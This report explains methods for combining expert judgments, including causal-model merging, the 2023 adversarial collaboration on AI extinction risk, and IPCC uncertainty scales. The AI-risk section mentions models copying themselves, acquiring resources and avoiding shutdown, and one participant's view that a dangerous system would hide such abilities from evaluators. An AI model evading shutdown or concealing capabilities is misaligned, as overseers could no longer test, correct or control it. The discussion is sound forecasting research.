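The table helps show why the conditions clash. Suppose, for simplicity, that the rule treats all arrows alike. To avoid the loop, it must reject one of the three arrows, say the one from famine to conflict, which Experts 1 and 2 support. A rule that favors neither answer must then accept an arrow when Expert 3 supports it and the other two don't. No other expert can have the same power, so Expert 3 wins every vote. If Expert 2 had it too, for example, the rule would create a loop whenever Expert 2 alone thought that conflict affects yields and Expert 3 alone thought that yields affect conflict.

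Bradley and colleagues do not recommend one way out for every case. The choice depends on the decision, on how the experts disagree and on how far the agency trusts them. They set aside only the option of allowing loops, and describe several others:

- **Agree on a time order.** If the experts agree on the order of events, and that causes come before effects, voting cannot produce a loop.
- **Require a large majority.** With m variables, more than (m − 1)/m of the experts must support an arrow. For the four famine variables that is more than three quarters, so all three experts would have to agree, and only the arrow from rainfall to yields would survive.
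- **Decide the arrows one at a time**, and reject any that would close a loop. Whoever chooses the order can then influence the result.
- **Choose the loop-free graph closest to the experts' graphs**, for example the one that differs from them on the fewest arrows.
- **Let one trusted expert draw the graph**, while everyone supplies probabilities.

For AI, ordering the variables by time looks most promising, but the office would have to put dates on them. Competition between companies encourages hasty deployment, which makes competition fiercer, so without dates the two variables form a loop. Replacing them with dated variables, such as "competition in 2028" and "deployment in 2029", avoids this.

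Voting on each arrow separately can also lose a conclusion that all the experts share. Suppose three experts think that competition makes loss of control more likely, one through rushed testing, another through secrecy and the third through weak security. Each arrow has only one supporter, so a majority vote rejects them all, and the group's graph shows no connection between competition and loss of control.

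Once there is a graph, the experts give a probability for each variable given its direct causes. The agency can then rely mostly on the climatologist for rainfall and on the political scientist for conflict. These varying weights can't make the group incoherent, as weights that varied from event to event could earlier, because the agency combines the probabilities for one variable at a time and then multiplies the results. The experts' task also gets easier, since a full set of probabilities for four yes-or-no variables takes 15 numbers, while a typical graph in the famine example needs only 9. But an expert who rejects an arrow may still have to say how likely conflict is "given low yields", and Bradley and colleagues leave open how best to interpret that answer.

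### Merging models that differ in detail

The voting rules assume that all the experts use the same variables. Alrajeh and colleagues drop this assumption and ask when one expert's model is a more detailed version of another's.

In one of their examples, two experts have models of domestic violence. Both include violence and arrests. In one model, violence makes victims more likely to call the police, and the calls lead to arrests. In the other, violence leads to arrests directly, and arrests affect later violence through formal and informal sanctions. The model with the calls is more detailed about what causes arrests. It "dominates" the other with respect to arrests if it meets three conditions:

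1. The direct causes of arrests in the simpler model are the last shared variables on the way to arrests in the detailed one. Here that variable is violence.
2. In the detailed model, outside factors can affect arrests only through those direct causes.
3. If someone sets all the other shared variables by hand, both models give the same answer about arrests.

Two models are compatible if, for every variable they share, one of them dominates. The merged model takes each shared variable's equation from the dominant model and keeps the variables that only one expert included. In the example, the merged model contains both the calls and the sanctions, so a policymaker could use it to study a program that changes both. Neither original model could represent such a program. The experts supplied arrows but no equations, so Alrajeh and colleagues had to assume that the equations agreed.

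Alrajeh and colleagues prove that merging compatible models never creates a loop and preserves the conclusions of each. They say their method meets all the 2014 conditions except the one against favoring "yes" or "no", which they consider unreasonable. When two models have the same variables, the merged graph contains an arrow only if both experts drew it. But the method returns no merged model when the experts contradict each other, which nearly gives up the requirement to accept any combination of graphs.

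A weaker version allows experts to list different causes. Two models of radicalization in American prisons both include disorder. One attributes it to corruption, lax management and prisoners' freedom to move around, and the other to rapid growth in prisoner numbers, deprivation and the use of inmates to keep order. The merged model lists all six causes, but it does not cover some combinations, such as a prison that is both corrupt and growing fast, because neither expert did.

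### Weighting models that contradict each other

If some models are incompatible, Alrajeh and colleagues weight the alternatives. Suppose one expert thinks that conflict causes famine only by reducing crop yields. A second thinks that conflict causes famine directly and does not affect yields. A third agrees with the second and adds that government corruption causes conflict. The second and third models are compatible with each other but not with the first. The policymaker's confidence in the three experts is 40%, 60% and 50%, respectively.

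She treats the experts' chances of being right as independent and multiplies the probabilities for each possible case. For example, the chance that only the first expert is right is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.08. She then leaves out the impossible combinations and the case in which nobody is right, and rescales the remaining probabilities.

| Who is right | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first expert | 0.08 | 14% |
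| Only the second | 0.18 | 32% |
| Only the third | 0.12 | 21% |
| The second and third | 0.18 | 32% |

To judge a program, she adds up the weights of the models in which it works. If fighting corruption would prevent famine in every model that includes corruption, its chance of working is 0.30 ÷ 0.56, or 54%. Like a logic tree, this method keeps rival theories separate until they reach the same outcome. Its weaknesses are that somebody has to choose her confidence figures and that it assumes the experts are independent, when those who trained together may make the same mistakes.

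### Experts with different focus areas

Alrajeh and colleagues treat a missing arrow between shared variables as the expert's denial of an effect. But an expert may have left out the arrow because she never looked for the effect. *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2018) therefore adds a focus set for each variable, which contains the variables that the expert considered as possible causes of it, including any she rejected.

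One model "can explain" another with respect to a variable if

- both models allow the same values for the variable,
- its focus set contains everything in the other model's focus set, and
- whenever someone sets the causes that the other expert considered, it can reproduce the other model's result under some background conditions.

In one example, substances A and B react chemically. A and B depend on inputs A′ and B′, which range from 1 to 3. The temperature is freezing, cool or hot. A "reaction expert" studied how temperature affects the reaction, and a "production expert" studied how it affects the supply of B.

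| | Reaction expert | Production expert |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of A | A′ | A′ |
| Amount of B | B′ | B′ + 2 if freezing, otherwise B′ |
| Reaction occurs if A + B is at least | 9 if freezing, 5 if cool, 4 if hot | 5 |
| Considered as causes of B | B′ | B′, temperature |
| Considered as causes of the reaction | A, B, temperature | A, B |

The reaction expert can explain the production expert's results about the reaction by assuming that the temperature was cool, since the threshold is then 5 in both models. The production expert can explain the reaction expert's results about B by assuming that it wasn't freezing. So the merged model uses the reaction expert's equation for the reaction and the production expert's equation for B.

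Suppose it is freezing, and A′ and B′ are both 3.

| | Reaction expert | Production expert | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 + 5 = 8 | 3 + 5 = 8 |
| Needed | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| Reaction? | No | Yes | No |
| Reaction if someone sets A to 4? | No (7) | Yes (9) | Yes (9) |

Adding A is useless under the reaction expert's model, because even the maximum of 5 would give a total of only 8, and it is unnecessary under the production expert's model. Adding one unit of A is the best choice only under the merged model.

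Some merges fail even when each variable passes the test. Suppose one expert thinks a light is on only when exactly one of two switches is on, and another thinks a single lever moves both switches together. In the merged model the light could never be on, although both experts allow that it can be. Friedenberg and Halpern treat such models as incompatible and call for more experiments. Merging can also create a causal loop, so they suggest laying one graph over the other first. If the combined arrows contain no loop, the merged model won't either.

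They also distrust strained explanations. The single assumption that it was cool explains all the production expert's results about the reaction. If an explanation needed a different background condition for almost every result, a policymaker could give the merged model less weight or refuse to merge the experts' models.

### An economist and a safety researcher

In an invented example, suppose a labor economist and a safety researcher both include the variable "AI deployed without human review" in their causal models. The economist considered two causes, labor costs and competition, and thinks either is enough. She assumes companies cannot shut down AI that runs without review, and she considered nothing else that might affect shutdown. The researcher considered only competition as a cause of unreviewed deployment. But he also considered whether staff practice working without AI, and he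 thinks shutdown fails only if they don't.

The economist can explain the researcher's view of deployment by supposing that labor costs were low. The researcher can explain the economist's view of shutdown by supposing that staff had no practice. The merged model therefore uses the economist's equation for deployment and the researcher's equation for shutdown. Suppose labor costs are high, competition is strong and staff have no practice.

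| Program | Economist | Researcher | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Shutdown fails | Shutdown fails | Shutdown fails |
| Weaken competition | Shutdown fails | Shutdown works | Shutdown fails |
| Require practice | Not in her model | Shutdown works | Shutdown works |

Both experts forecast the same outcome if the government does nothing, so a survey of forecasts would have shown no disagreement. An office that consulted only the researcher might have spent its money on weakening competition.

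### What can still go wrong

The experts must mean the same thing by the variables they share. Alrajeh and colleagues say their method cannot handle one name with two meanings. For example, the economist might count AI as "deployed without human review" when nobody checks each output, while the researcher might count it only when nobody can interrupt the AI. The merged model would then connect one expert's causes of one condition to the other's effects of a different condition. The panel should apply the clairvoyance test to "AI deployed without human review" before anyone writes an equation.

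Experts must also state equations, which is hard to do for events that have never happened. An expert who is unsure can offer several models with a probability for each, but every model still needs equations.

The organizer has to ask each expert about every missing arrow, "Did you look for this effect and find none, or did you not look?" If the researcher had studied labor costs and found that they don't matter, he and the economist would really disagree about deployment, and the method would not merge their models.

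An expert who considers more causes can still be wrong. The reaction expert has to match the production expert's results at only one temperature or more, not at all of them. Nobody else checked the threshold of 9 for freezing conditions, and the merged model's advice to add A depends on it. Before acting on a merged model, the office should find out which equations its preferred program depends on and have someone else examine those that only one expert has studied.

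Often each expert considered something that the other did not. Suppose the economist studied only how labor costs affect unreviewed deployment, and the researcher studied only how AI reliability affects it. Neither focus set contains the other, so the "can explain" test fails. Russo and Somers (2026) show in *Operationalising Relative Causal Knowledge* that when two experts each know the average effect of one cause on a shared outcome, infinitely many joint models usually fit both reports, so the problem is not just which merging rule to choose.

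For example, suppose half of companies have high labor costs and, independently, half have reliable AI. The economist finds that high labor costs raise the share of companies that deploy AI without review from 20% to 40%, on average. The researcher finds the same effect for reliable AI. Among companies with both, the share could be anything from 40% to 80%. If the two effects add up, it is 50%.

Russo and Somers use research on adult earnings to show what one can calculate by assuming that separate effects add up. A year with a much better teacher (by one standard deviation) is associated with about 1.3% higher earnings, and a childhood year in a much better county with about 0.5% higher earnings. If the effects add up, eighteen years in a county that much worse would lower earnings by about 9%, and about seven years with such teachers would offset that. But seven would not be enough if good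 teachers help less in poor neighborhoods. The two original findings can't show whether they do, so the experts need data in which both causes vary.

One response is for experts to keep their own models instead of merging them. D'Acunto and Battiloro (2025), in *The Relativity of Causal Knowledge*, treat every causal model as one subject's partial view. In their framework, two experts exchange findings through a simpler shared model that is consistent with both of theirs about the effects of interventions. This suits experts who will never accept each other's variables, but Russo and Somers's result applies here too, so the experts' separate findings may not determine the shared model.

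## Does bringing opposed experts together produce a shared question?

When an analyst merges two experts' models, the experts may never learn how their views were used, let alone accept the result. In an adversarial collaboration, the opposed experts design a test themselves and agree in advance what each possible result would mean, which makes it harder for the losing side to explain the result away.

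The psychologist Daniel Kahneman introduced the term "adversarial collaboration", according to *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk*. The rules encourage each side to describe the other's position fairly, and a neutral umpire often enforces them. Psychologists still use the method. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues applied it to a dispute over, roughly, whether members of a minority stand out so much that people overestimate their numbers.

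Psychologists can test such a claim in a laboratory, but nobody can run an experiment on whether AI will destroy humanity by 2100. Opponents in that debate therefore have to look for cruxes that will have answers much sooner.

### The 2023 collaboration on AI risk

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%. Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on short-term questions, gave a median of 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments. Some readers suspected that the two sides had not engaged with each other enough.

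The institute therefore tried again with a smaller group in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project. Eleven "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The organizers expected the eleven "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, to put it above 10%. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on an online forum and met in pairs on video every two weeks to summarize each other's views and look for cruxes.

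On paper, everyone was answering the same question, because the organizers had defined its terms carefully. An existential catastrophe meant that, before 2100, humanity either went extinct or began a collapse in which world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. AI would count as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of researchers believed that the catastrophe would not have happened without developments in AI after 2022.

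| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Even this small convergence owed little to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously, which happened outside the project. Another went from 65% to 55%, partly because of scenarios in which AI takes over but people survive, which fall outside the definition. The skeptics moved in both directions, so their median rose while their mean fell. In the institute's journal article on this work, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), the subtitle changed from "the potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration to "the limits".

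### Misunderstanding or worldview?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap: poor engagement or understanding, different expectations for the years to 2030, different expectations for the longer term, and differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

The evidence on whether the two sides understood each other comes mainly from a final survey, which asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The two groups' lists matched well. Skeptics said that killing everyone is hard and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical, and the concerned participants attributed the same arguments to them. The skeptics knew that the concerned participants worried about rapid progress and the difficulty of aligning AI, which means getting it to pursue the goals people intend.

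The report's summary calls this "moderate evidence" against misunderstanding, while its conclusion calls it "strong evidence". "Moderate" seems right, because some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them, and people can repeat an argument accurately while taking its key words to mean something else.

The evidence on worldviews consists of the participants' written reasons and calls. A concerned participant with the alias Teshi aptly described how skeptics tend to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants tend to list the things that must go right for humanity to survive. Each group then multiplies the probabilities on its list. Suppose each list has five items and each item, given the ones before it, has a probability of 50%. Both products are about 3%, but the skeptic has calculated the chance of extinction and the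 concerned participant the chance of survival.

The skeptics and the concerned participants mostly started from different lists. Someone who used both would notice that the answers conflict and would have to revise some of the probabilities. Skeptics also pointed out that societies have usually changed slowly in the past, while the concerned participants pointed out that many large animals died out after humans arrived. Rosenberg and colleagues could not say why people preferred one way of reasoning to the other, but suggest that training, personality and social incentives may all contribute.

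### How much is a crux worth?

To test whether expectations for 2030 explained the gap, the participants and organizers collected about 250 ideas for cruxes. The organizers turned the most promising ideas into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each, and four more detailed ones that took about an hour. For each question, participants estimated the probability of a "yes" and the probability of catastrophe if the answer was "yes". The probability of catastrophe if the answer was "no" follows from these two estimates and the person's overall forecast.

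Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated each question's value of information, which measures how much a person expects to learn from the answer. U stands for an existential catastrophe and C for a "yes" to the crux.

Value of information = P(C) × KL(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U | not C), P(U)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability is from another:

KL(p, q) = p × log(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q)).

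The logarithms are to base 10. Suppose a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happens. If p is the right probability, KL(p, q) is how much higher their score would be, on average, for saying p instead of q. Logarithms also make a move from 0.1% to 0.2% count for more than it would on an ordinary scale, which matters when half the participants start near zero.

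In the report's example, a concerned participant puts the risk of catastrophe at 25%. A crux has a 20% chance of a "yes", which would lower the risk to 6.2%, while a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. The divergences are 0.0536 for "yes" and 0.0025 for "no", so the value of information is

0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.0127.

Most of the crux's value to this person comes from the unlikely "yes". Learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would be worth 0.244 to them, so the crux is worth about 5% as much.

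That was typical of each concerned participant's best question. The corresponding figure for skeptics was 9.5%, but only because they had so little uncertainty to remove. A comparable crux would move a skeptic from 1% to either 3.4% or 0.4%. The figures for both groups are probably somewhat too high, because they use each person's highest value from more than thirty rough estimates, which tends to be an overestimate.

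Several popular topics had no value for the median person in either group. They included whether American economic growth will average 4% or more until 2030, whether the US government will require testing before AI systems are deployed, and whether AI will divide Democrats from Republicans.

### Would the answer bring opponents closer?

A crux can be informative to both sides without bringing them together. The value of discrimination measures whether two people would disagree less once they knew the answer. It defines the disagreement between forecasts p and q as

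D(p, q) = KL(p, q) + KL(q, p),

and subtracts the disagreement expected after the crux from the present disagreement:

Value of discrimination = D now − [c × D if "yes" + (1 − c) × D if "no"].

Here c is a compromise between the two people's probabilities of a "yes", calculated as the geometric mean of their odds. A positive result means they should converge, and a negative result means they should move apart.

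The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. This question, in its short or long version, was the most unifying one for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. The table shows the forecasts of a typical pair, Blake and Yael (both aliases).

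| | Blake, skeptic | Yael, concerned | Gap in points | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If METR finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

Blake put the chance of a "yes" at 15% and Yael at 31.5%, which gives a compromise of 22.2%. The expected disagreement is therefore 0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401, or about 0.467. This is 0.026, or slightly more than 5%, below the present 0.493.

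Rosenberg and colleagues apply that percentage to the gap and say it would shrink from 22.7 to 21.5 points. Averaging the two gaps directly gives 21.7, so about 95% of the disagreement would remain either way.

Blake and Yael would disagree about whether resolving the crux will bring their forecasts closer. Using Yael's 31.5% probability of a "yes", the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because no one can expect evidence to move their own forecast in a particular direction. Using Blake's 15%, it falls to 20.9. The expected convergence therefore comes from Blake's belief that METR will probably find nothing and that Yael will then have to lower the forecast.

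Other questions would probably increase disagreement. The worst was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their estimates of the risk had halved. Riley, a concerned participant who put the risk at 30%, would lower that estimate to 15% if they did and raise it to 33.8% if they did not. Claire, a skeptic who put the risk at 0.0000001%, would not change that estimate in either case. Since both expected a "no", the measure predicts that their disagreement will grow by about 10%.

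These results show that no single question about 2030 could settle much of the disagreement. Everything observed by 2030 might together settle more, but we can't tell from these results, because nobody forecast what they would think if several surprising things happened together.

### One definition, different stories

The project gave both groups the same definition and list of questions, but they cared about different parts of the list. The percentages below compare each question with the oracle, for the median person in each group.

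| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 2.43% | 0% |
| Major powers officially at war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| Wide acceptance, among people who have studied it carefully, of a theoretical solution to alignment | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| METR finds dangerous abilities (detailed version) | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
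| Superforecasters are 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% |

The concerned participants wanted to know whether anyone can control an AI system's goals, while many skeptics wanted to know whether anything could kill everybody. Both questions are about the same catastrophe, but they come from different accounts of what would cause it, so an answer to one may not interest someone thinking about the other. Of the questions about 2030, each group would also learn most from whether people like themselves change their minds.

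Whether the groups' top questions had anything else in common depends on how the questions are ranked. Rosenberg and colleagues, who say they did not, ranked them by the raw value of information, which puts the METR question eighth for the skeptics. Ranked by the share of the oracle's value, it is second for the skeptics and among the top five for the concerned, so the groups share at least one important question.

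Even people on the same side could draw opposite conclusions from the same event. One question was whether world output would, in some year by 2070, exceed its previous record by at least 15%. Ten participants thought such growth would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight a lower risk and four no difference. Vincent and Stella, both in the concerned group, disagreed. Vincent thought AI able to transform the economy would have much in common with AI able to end the world, so such growth would raise his forecast of catastrophe from about 30% to 60%. Stella had noticed that the fine print excluded production by AI outside human control. She took a "yes" to mean that people had learned to control very powerful AI, which would lower her forecast from about 10% to 1%. The gap between them would therefore widen from about 20 points to 59.

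The METR question had the same problem. Kim, a skeptic, would move from 0.02% to 5% after a "yes", imagining an AI that spreads like a virus. Ume, a concerned participant, would move from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a dangerous system would hide such abilities, so one that displayed them would probably be well-behaved. James, another skeptic, pointed out that a model might have the abilities "only barely". A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project argued that one of the criteria was much harder to meet than the others and would take a team of engineers if humans had to do it.

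A question can pass the clairvoyance test and still leave experts with different events in mind, because a "yes" can come about in many ways. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that two people might appear to disagree about how to react when they would react identically to the same actual event. An organizer could check this by having both sides write down what they picture if the answer is "yes", then swapping the descriptions and asking for new forecasts. If Ume judged the virus Kim had pictured, their forecasts might well move in the same direction.

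### Do the groups agree about the next thousand years?

The definition of catastrophe left out many outcomes that people worry about. One reader, who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, called the focus on extinction "confusing and possibly misleading". This reader otherwise agreed with the concerned group, but thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general.

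Asking about a less severe outcome reduced the disagreement only a little. The two groups' median estimates of the chance that AI kills more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 were 32% and 1%.

At a participant's suggestion, the organizers then asked about a much wider set of harms over a thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in the median country's well-being from 5.7 at the time to below 4 on a 10-point scale. The median probability given to at least one of these harms occurring was 40% among the concerned participants and 30% among the skeptics.

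| When one of the harms occurs | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

(The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is the median answer to a separate question.)

The two groups give similar totals but disagree about timing. The concerned participants expect the danger this century, while the skeptics expect most of it later and are more worried than the concerned participants about the period after 2100. Presumably many concerned participants think that if humanity gets through this century, it will have solved the problem.

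The two groups probably also disagree about the kind of harm, which the totals don't show. For the years before 2100, the skeptics' medians add up to 6.5% for the two kinds of low well-being (with and without deliberate misuse by people) and to less than 0.1% for the three kinds of extinction. The concerned participants' medians add up to 3% for low well-being and 15.5% for extinction. The survey didn't ask which harms participants expected after 2100, so the skeptics' later worries could be about extinction or something milder.

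For a government office choosing between programs, the wider question is so broad that it mostly hides the disagreement. A budget for the next ten years depends a lot on whether the chance of disaster before 2100 is 35% or 7.6%, and on whether the disaster would be extinction or a surveillance state. The wider question did correct the impression, which someone who knew only the skeptics' 0.12% might have had, that they were complacent about AI. Several of them said that even a 1% risk was high. Both groups could support work whose benefits last for centuries, such as building institutions that can keep AI under control.

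The survey also asked about the longer term. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI will surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields (88% for the concerned, 90% for the skeptics). But they disagreed about when AI will displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045, and the median skeptic said 2450. Some skeptics expected a long tail of tasks that still need people, slow progress in robotics, or a decision not to deploy the technology widely.

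That gap of 405 years may partly reflect different interpretations of the question. The reader who objected to the focus on extinction also asked whether "displaced" covers a world in which people follow the advice of AI systems that really represent their interests. Someone who counts that world would give an earlier date than someone who doesn't, even if both expect the same future.

### What has happened since

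The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions that had answers by 2025. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%.

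Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-term risks. The results therefore don't vindicate the concerned side on existential risk. Rosenberg and colleagues hoped the 2030 results would give early clues about whose methods work better, but on this evidence, accuracy about 2030 may do little to help identify who is right about 2100.

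Even striking progress in AI might not change either side's view of the risk. One crux from 2023 asked whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the open problems on David Hilbert's 1900 list, or the Collatz conjecture. The median skeptic put the probability at 20% and the median concerned participant at 10%, but almost nobody thought the answer mattered much for the risk. If it were "yes", the median skeptic would put the risk at 0.12% and the median concerned participant at 20%, close to where both groups ended the project.

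The METR question runs until the end of 2030, and an alarming incident before then might not settle it. If AI agents broke into a company's computers, for example, that would not by itself establish that models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Another 2023 crux lists autonomous hacking as "power-seeking behavior", but its answer is "yes" only if the developers then try to disable or destroy the system. An expert could reasonably become more worried after such a break-in even if the answer to both questions was still "no".

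### Recruitment, numbers and incentives

The organizers chose people for their disagreement, which left out everyone in the middle, so the gap of roughly 20 points can't be used to estimate how much AI experts in general disagree. The groups also differed in profession. Most skeptics were generalist forecasters, while the concerned participants were specialists whom staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, had recommended or approved. This makes it hard to tell a disagreement about AI from a disagreement between two professional cultures. A project with skeptical AI researchers on one side and worried superforecasters on the other would help separate the two.

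With eleven people in each group, most of the crux rankings are unreliable. Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly resampled their participants to see how often the order changed. The concerned group's top questions mostly stayed at the top. For the skeptics, the question about superforecasters changing their minds ranked above each of the others in about 75% of samples, but the order of many lower questions was mostly noise.

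The organizers paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week, which rewards effort, but nobody can reward them for being right about 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on accuracy comes slowly in this field and that good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Cruxes are meant to supply such proxies, but they depend on people knowing what would change their minds.

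There is some evidence that people don't know very well how future events would change their forecasts. One crux was whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. Concerned participants put the median risk of existential catastrophe after a "yes" at 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, but at 17% when they spent an hour on essentially the same one. The disasters had gone from raising their forecast to slightly lowering it. The concerned participants had also often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet three of them lowered those forecasts within weeks when governments began to pay attention.

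## How do climate and AI assessments report experts who worry about different things?

Governments usually rely on assessments, reports in which a large group of experts reviews the research on a subject, rather than staging debates like the one between the skeptics and the concerned participants. The best known assessments come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body founded in 1988. Its experts include glaciologists, crop scientists and energy economists, who worry about different consequences of climate change and rarely try to reduce those worries to one number.

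### Agreeing on the questions

Three IPCC working groups each write a volume: one on the physical climate, one on impacts and adaptation, and one on cutting emissions. Experts nominated by governments and other organizations first meet to draft an outline of each volume. The IPCC selects the authors only after its member governments have amended and approved the outlines. When the authors have finished, governments go through a short summary for policymakers line by line.

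The office that ran the AI panel wrote the panel's question alone. The IPCC's procedure gives an assessment's future users and subject experts a chance to notice what is missing, but it also gives governments a chance to keep out topics they find awkward.

Even with agreed chapter headings, people could mean different things by the same words. The IPCC's *Guidance note* acknowledges that the working groups had not used "risk" consistently. A physicist might call the chance of a heatwave a risk, while someone who studies impacts might mean the deaths it causes. *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Reisinger, Howden and colleagues, 2020) gave all three groups one definition for that assessment, which was published from 2021 to 2023. It defines risk as the potential for adverse consequences for people or ecosystems, allowing for differences in their values and objectives.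 The definition also covers harm from responses to climate change, such as biofuel plantations that push up food prices.

The definition is broad enough to include everybody's worry, so it provides no way to decide which matters most. But authors who follow it have to say who or what would be harmed, so readers are less likely to mistake the probability of hot weather for the probability of deaths.

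### Likelihood and confidence

IPCC authors express uncertainty on two scales. One of them, likelihood, expresses probability in words with fixed meanings. "Virtually certain" means at least 99%, "very likely" at least 90%, "likely" at least 66% and "unlikely" at most 33%. These definitions prevent the kind of disagreement Morgan described on an American advisory board, where the probabilities that experts attached to "likely" differed by a factor of 10,000.

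Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on how good the evidence is and how much experts agree about it. Suppose two security specialists both put the likelihood of an AI-assisted attack at 10%, but one has studied dozens of attempted attacks and the other is guessing. An assessor would have much more confidence in the first specialist's estimate. Authors can also state their confidence in a finding without giving a probability.

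"Low confidence" is still ambiguous, because it can mean either that there is little evidence or that there is plenty but experts interpret it differently. The scale also doesn't show whether the experts who disagree had the same event in mind, so readers have to go to the chapter to find out.

The IPCC removes one source of disagreement by making its projections conditional. It estimates how much warming a given emissions path would cause, but doesn't assign probabilities to the paths, which depend on political choices. Two scientists who disagree about what governments will do can therefore agree on how much warming very high emissions would cause.

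### Five reasons for concern

In a 1992 treaty, countries agreed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate. How much warming is dangerous depends partly on values, so the IPCC's Third Assessment in 2001 offered no single threshold. It set out five "reasons for concern", which later assessments have kept:

- unique and threatened systems, such as coral reefs
- extreme weather events
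- the distribution of impacts, meaning who suffers most
- global aggregate impacts, such as total economic damage
- large-scale singular events, such as the collapse of an ice sheet

For each reason for concern, experts judge the levels of warming at which the risk becomes moderate, high and very high. They show the results as five colored columns, known as burning embers, and do not add them up. In the Sixth Assessment, the risk to threatened systems becomes very high at about 1.5°C of warming, with a range of 1.2 to 2.0°C. The risk from extreme weather becomes very high at about 2.0°C. A reader who cares most about reefs and one who insures houses can each find the column that concerns them.

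The format still involves some value judgments. The fourth column adds up gains and losses across countries, so gains in one country can hide losses in another. Also, "high" in one column is not necessarily as bad as "high" in another.

### The dispute over ice sheets

The hardest disagreement for the IPCC has been among scientists over which processes to include when calculating sea level. Much of West Antarctica's ice rests on rock below sea level. As warm water drives the edge of the ice back into deeper basins, thicker ice reaches the sea and may flow out faster, causing further retreat. A second possible process begins when the floating ice in front of a glacier breaks up and leaves a tall cliff. If the cliff is too tall to support its own weight, it collapses and exposes another, perhaps even taller. Nobody has seen repeated collapses destroy a large ice sheet, and many models leave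 them out.

The table shows how successive assessments treated rapid ice loss. The baselines and end dates differ slightly.

| Assessment | Projected rise by about 2100 | Treatment of rapid ice loss |
|---|---|---|
| Third (2001) | 9–88 cm | Major loss from West Antarctica judged very unlikely this century |
| Fourth (2007) | 18–59 cm | Future rapid changes in ice flow left out |
| Fifth (2013), very high emissions | 52–98 cm | A collapse could add several tenths of a meter |
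| Sixth (2021), very high emissions | 63–101 cm | Only processes understood with at least medium confidence |
| Sixth, storyline | Approaching 2 m | Both kinds of instability included |

Between 2001 and 2007 the top of the range fell by 29 cm, even though scientists had become less sure that the ice was stable, because the later range was for a narrower question. Similarly, the security specialist's estimate fell from 10% to 4% when the office made its question precise.

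The Sixth Assessment reported the dispute instead of settling it. For very high emissions, it gave a likely range of 63 to 101 cm of sea-level rise, with medium confidence. A second projection, with low confidence, widened the range to 63 to 160 cm by adding two sources: a model in which ice cliffs collapse, and *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), in which Bamber, Oppenheimer, Cooke and colleagues elicited judgments from 22 ice-sheet specialists. The assessment took the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound across the methods instead of averaging them.

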